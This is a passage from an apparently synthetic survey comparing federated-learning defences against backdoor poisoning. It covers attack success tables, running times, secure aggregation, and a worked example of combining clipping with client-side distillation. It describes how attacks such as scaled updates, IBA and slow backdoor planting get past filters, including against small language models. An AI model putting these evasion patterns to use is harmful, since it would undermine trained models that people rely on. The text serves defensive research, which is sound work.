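| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 | – |

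Trimmed mean stopped the scaled attack but failed against patient attackers. Krum did the opposite. It selected one of the scaled updates because they were close to each other, even though they were far from the honest ones.

RLR's low attack success rates came with a large loss of accuracy. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch with no attackers, RLR reached an accuracy of 27.9% and FoolsGold 10.2%, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg, 73.3% for norm clipping and 68.2% for Krum. RLR's attack success rate also reached 100% at some point during each of the three 300-round attacks in the table, so its averages over the last 30 rounds don't show how widely the rate varied.

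Against the fixed trigger, FLAME's filter did worse than rejecting clients at random. Only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious, while in rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of all updates were malicious on average. Because FLAME removed mostly honest updates, the attackers had a larger share of the average.

IBA, which trains a network to generate its triggers, defeated almost every defence in the table. Its triggers already fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before the attackers had poisoned it. Like the anti-distillation trigger that worked on clean CIFAR-10 models, these triggers would remain a threat even if the server removed every malicious update. Some of the people behind *BackFed* also developed IBA, so they had an interest in its success, but they had not designed any of the defences in the table.

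The results depend heavily on the setup. *Defending the Edge*, which proposes a rival defence, also used CIFAR-10 but distributed the data evenly. The table compares its attack success rates (in per cent) for BadNets with those Dao and colleagues reported for a fixed trigger.

| Defence | *BackFed*, uneven data | *Defending the Edge* (2025), even data |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 88.4 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 12.5 |
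| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 2.2 |

FLAME and Multi-Krum swap ranks between papers. Uneven data may explain FLAME's failure in *BackFed*, since it makes honest updates differ more. Dao and colleagues also gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not know. FLTrust did fairly well in *Defending the Edge*, with an average attack success rate of 11.0% over six attacks and an accuracy of 85.7%. Because results for the same defence vary so much, a distillation defence that beats FLAME in one setup might not beat it in another.

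The same named attack can also vary in strength between experiments. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's official code allowed pixel values that cannot occur in a real image, and the attack became much weaker when they corrected this. If the RKD experiments used that code, RKD and the defences it was compared with were all tested against an attack that would not work as well in practice. The distributed attack was also weaker than a fixed trigger when the server picked attackers at random, because the parts of the trigger no longer reached the model together. BDPFL's tests included all three attackers in every round, so the attack was not weakened in this way.

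### Running time

Alharbi and colleagues measured how long several defences take. The last column scales those times to 1,000 rounds, assuming the time per round stays the same.

| Defence | Seconds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RLR | 0.020 | 20 seconds |
| FLAME | 37.064 | 10.3 hours |
| RKD | 42.029 | 11.7 hours |
| FedDF | 141.714 | 39.4 hours |
| FedBE | 198.765 | 55.2 hours |

These times are presumably per round, but the paper does not state this or name the hardware or dataset. RKD appears to take only slightly longer than FLAME, although both take far longer than RLR. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, simple rules such as Krum, trimmed mean and RLR took between 0.36 and 0.44 seconds per aggregation, compared with 0.35 for plain averaging.

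RKD's speed advantage over FedDF is surprising because both methods distil, and RKD has to filter the clients first. Alharbi and colleagues attribute this speed to clustering single scores instead of full models. That could explain why RKD keeps up with FLAME, but not why it is faster than FedDF, which does no clustering. RKD may have used fewer teachers after filtering or made fewer passes through the reference data.

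Multi-teacher distillation takes more computation as the number of teachers and the amount of reference data grow. With 30 teachers and 8,000 reference images, a server must compute 240,000 sets of predictions each round before training the student. MultiKD's clean dataset is much smaller, but Zhang and colleagues report no running times and list computational efficiency as future work.

Client-side distillation adds almost nothing to the server's work, but each client trains two models instead of one, which roughly doubles its computation. This matters more for phones than for hospitals, since a server may drop clients that take too long to reply.

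### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation often hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients want to send 0.2 and 0.3 and secretly agree on the number 7. The first sends 0.2 + 7 = 7.2 and the second sends 0.3 − 7 = −6.7. The server can compute the sum, 0.5, but not what either client contributed. With more clients, each pair can agree on its own random number.

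MultiKD and RKD cannot work when the server receives only the sum of the client updates, because the server has to run or compare individual client models. Most aggregation-based defences have the same problem. Liu and colleagues point out that clipping and outlier detection require access to each update. The server could still clip the sum, but it could not identify which client had made it so large.

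Some aggregation-based defences can work without exposing individual client updates. RFA approximates the geometric median of the client models through repeated secure averages, and ShieldFL computes cosine similarities on encrypted updates. Liu and colleagues consider both resource-intensive. CRFL clips the aggregated model and adds noise to it, so it never needs an individual update.

SPFL and BDPFL work with secure aggregation because honest clients do all the distillation themselves. The table compares the requirements of several defences.

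| Defence | Reference data | Secure aggregation | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold, FLAME | None | No | No |
| FLTrust | Clean data on the server | No | No |
| CRFL | None | Yes | No |
| MultiKD | Clean, labelled data on the server | No | No |
| RKD | Unlabelled data on the server | No | No |
| SPFL | Client's own training data | Yes | No |
| Cronus | Shared, unlabelled data | No | Yes |

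Dao and colleagues did not test defences that need clean data on the server because they consider this requirement incompatible with the privacy goals of federated learning. The objection applies to both FLTrust and MultiKD. It is less serious if the server can use public images than if it needs medical scans from the clients' own patients.

Aggregation-based defences have stronger theoretical support. Some aggregation rules come with proofs that training will succeed despite a limited number of malicious clients, though these proofs do not rule out backdoors. CRFL's certificate does cover backdoors. *FLIP*, a client-side defence, offers a proof that its training lowers attack success. Its clients reconstruct likely triggers, add them to their images and train on the correct labels. The evidence that MultiKD, RKD and SPFL stop backdoors is experimental.

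### Small models and few language tests

These experiments used small networks. SPFL used a network with about 0.2 million parameters for MNIST and a ResNet-18 with 11 million for CIFAR-10. RKD also used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues kept their models below 20 million parameters to suit devices with limited resources.

Multi-teacher distillation would be much more demanding with large language models. At four bytes per parameter, 30 copies of an 11-million-parameter network take up 1.3 gigabytes, while 30 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model take up 840 gigabytes. If clients trained and sent only small add-on modules, the server could store one base model and 30 modules, but the server would still have to run every teacher on the reference data.

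The tests of MultiKD, RKD and SPFL did not include language models, but Wu and colleagues used the language model DistilBERT in their unlearning experiments. Dao and colleagues attacked two small language models, one that predicts the next word in Reddit comments and one that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Without a defence, model replacement succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the backdoors were still almost as strong 200 rounds after the attack ended.

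### Combining the two approaches

RKD and DROP combine filtering with distillation on the server. Liu and colleagues suggest combining SPFL on the clients with any aggregation rule on the server, though their experiments used plain averaging.

The linear example shows why adding norm clipping could help. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and the global model has a weight of 5 on the yellow square, where anything above 2 makes the backdoor work. Honest clients try to bring the weight down to zero, while the attackers push it up as far as they can. If the server limits each client's change to 3, honest clients send 2 and attackers send 8 in the first round:

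$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 8 = 3.8$$

The weight falls to 2.6 in the second round and 1.68 in the third, which disables the backdoor. It settles near 1.29. With clipping alone, the honest clients would leave the weight unchanged and the attackers would raise it by 0.9 per round. The attackers could scale their updates to outweigh any correction if client-side distillation were the only defence.

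The clipping limit has to be tight enough, because with a limit of 5 the weight would settle at about 2.14 and the backdoor would survive. Clipping also requires the server to see individual updates, so this combination gives up secure aggregation, one of the main advantages of client-side distillation.

A server that already has clean data could combine FLTrust with MultiKD. It could use the data to score each client and give trusted clients more weight, both when it averages their models and when it uses them as teachers. This would address MultiKD's weakness of treating honest and malicious teachers equally, without requiring more data. It would not stop an attacker who plants the backdoor slowly enough to earn a high score.
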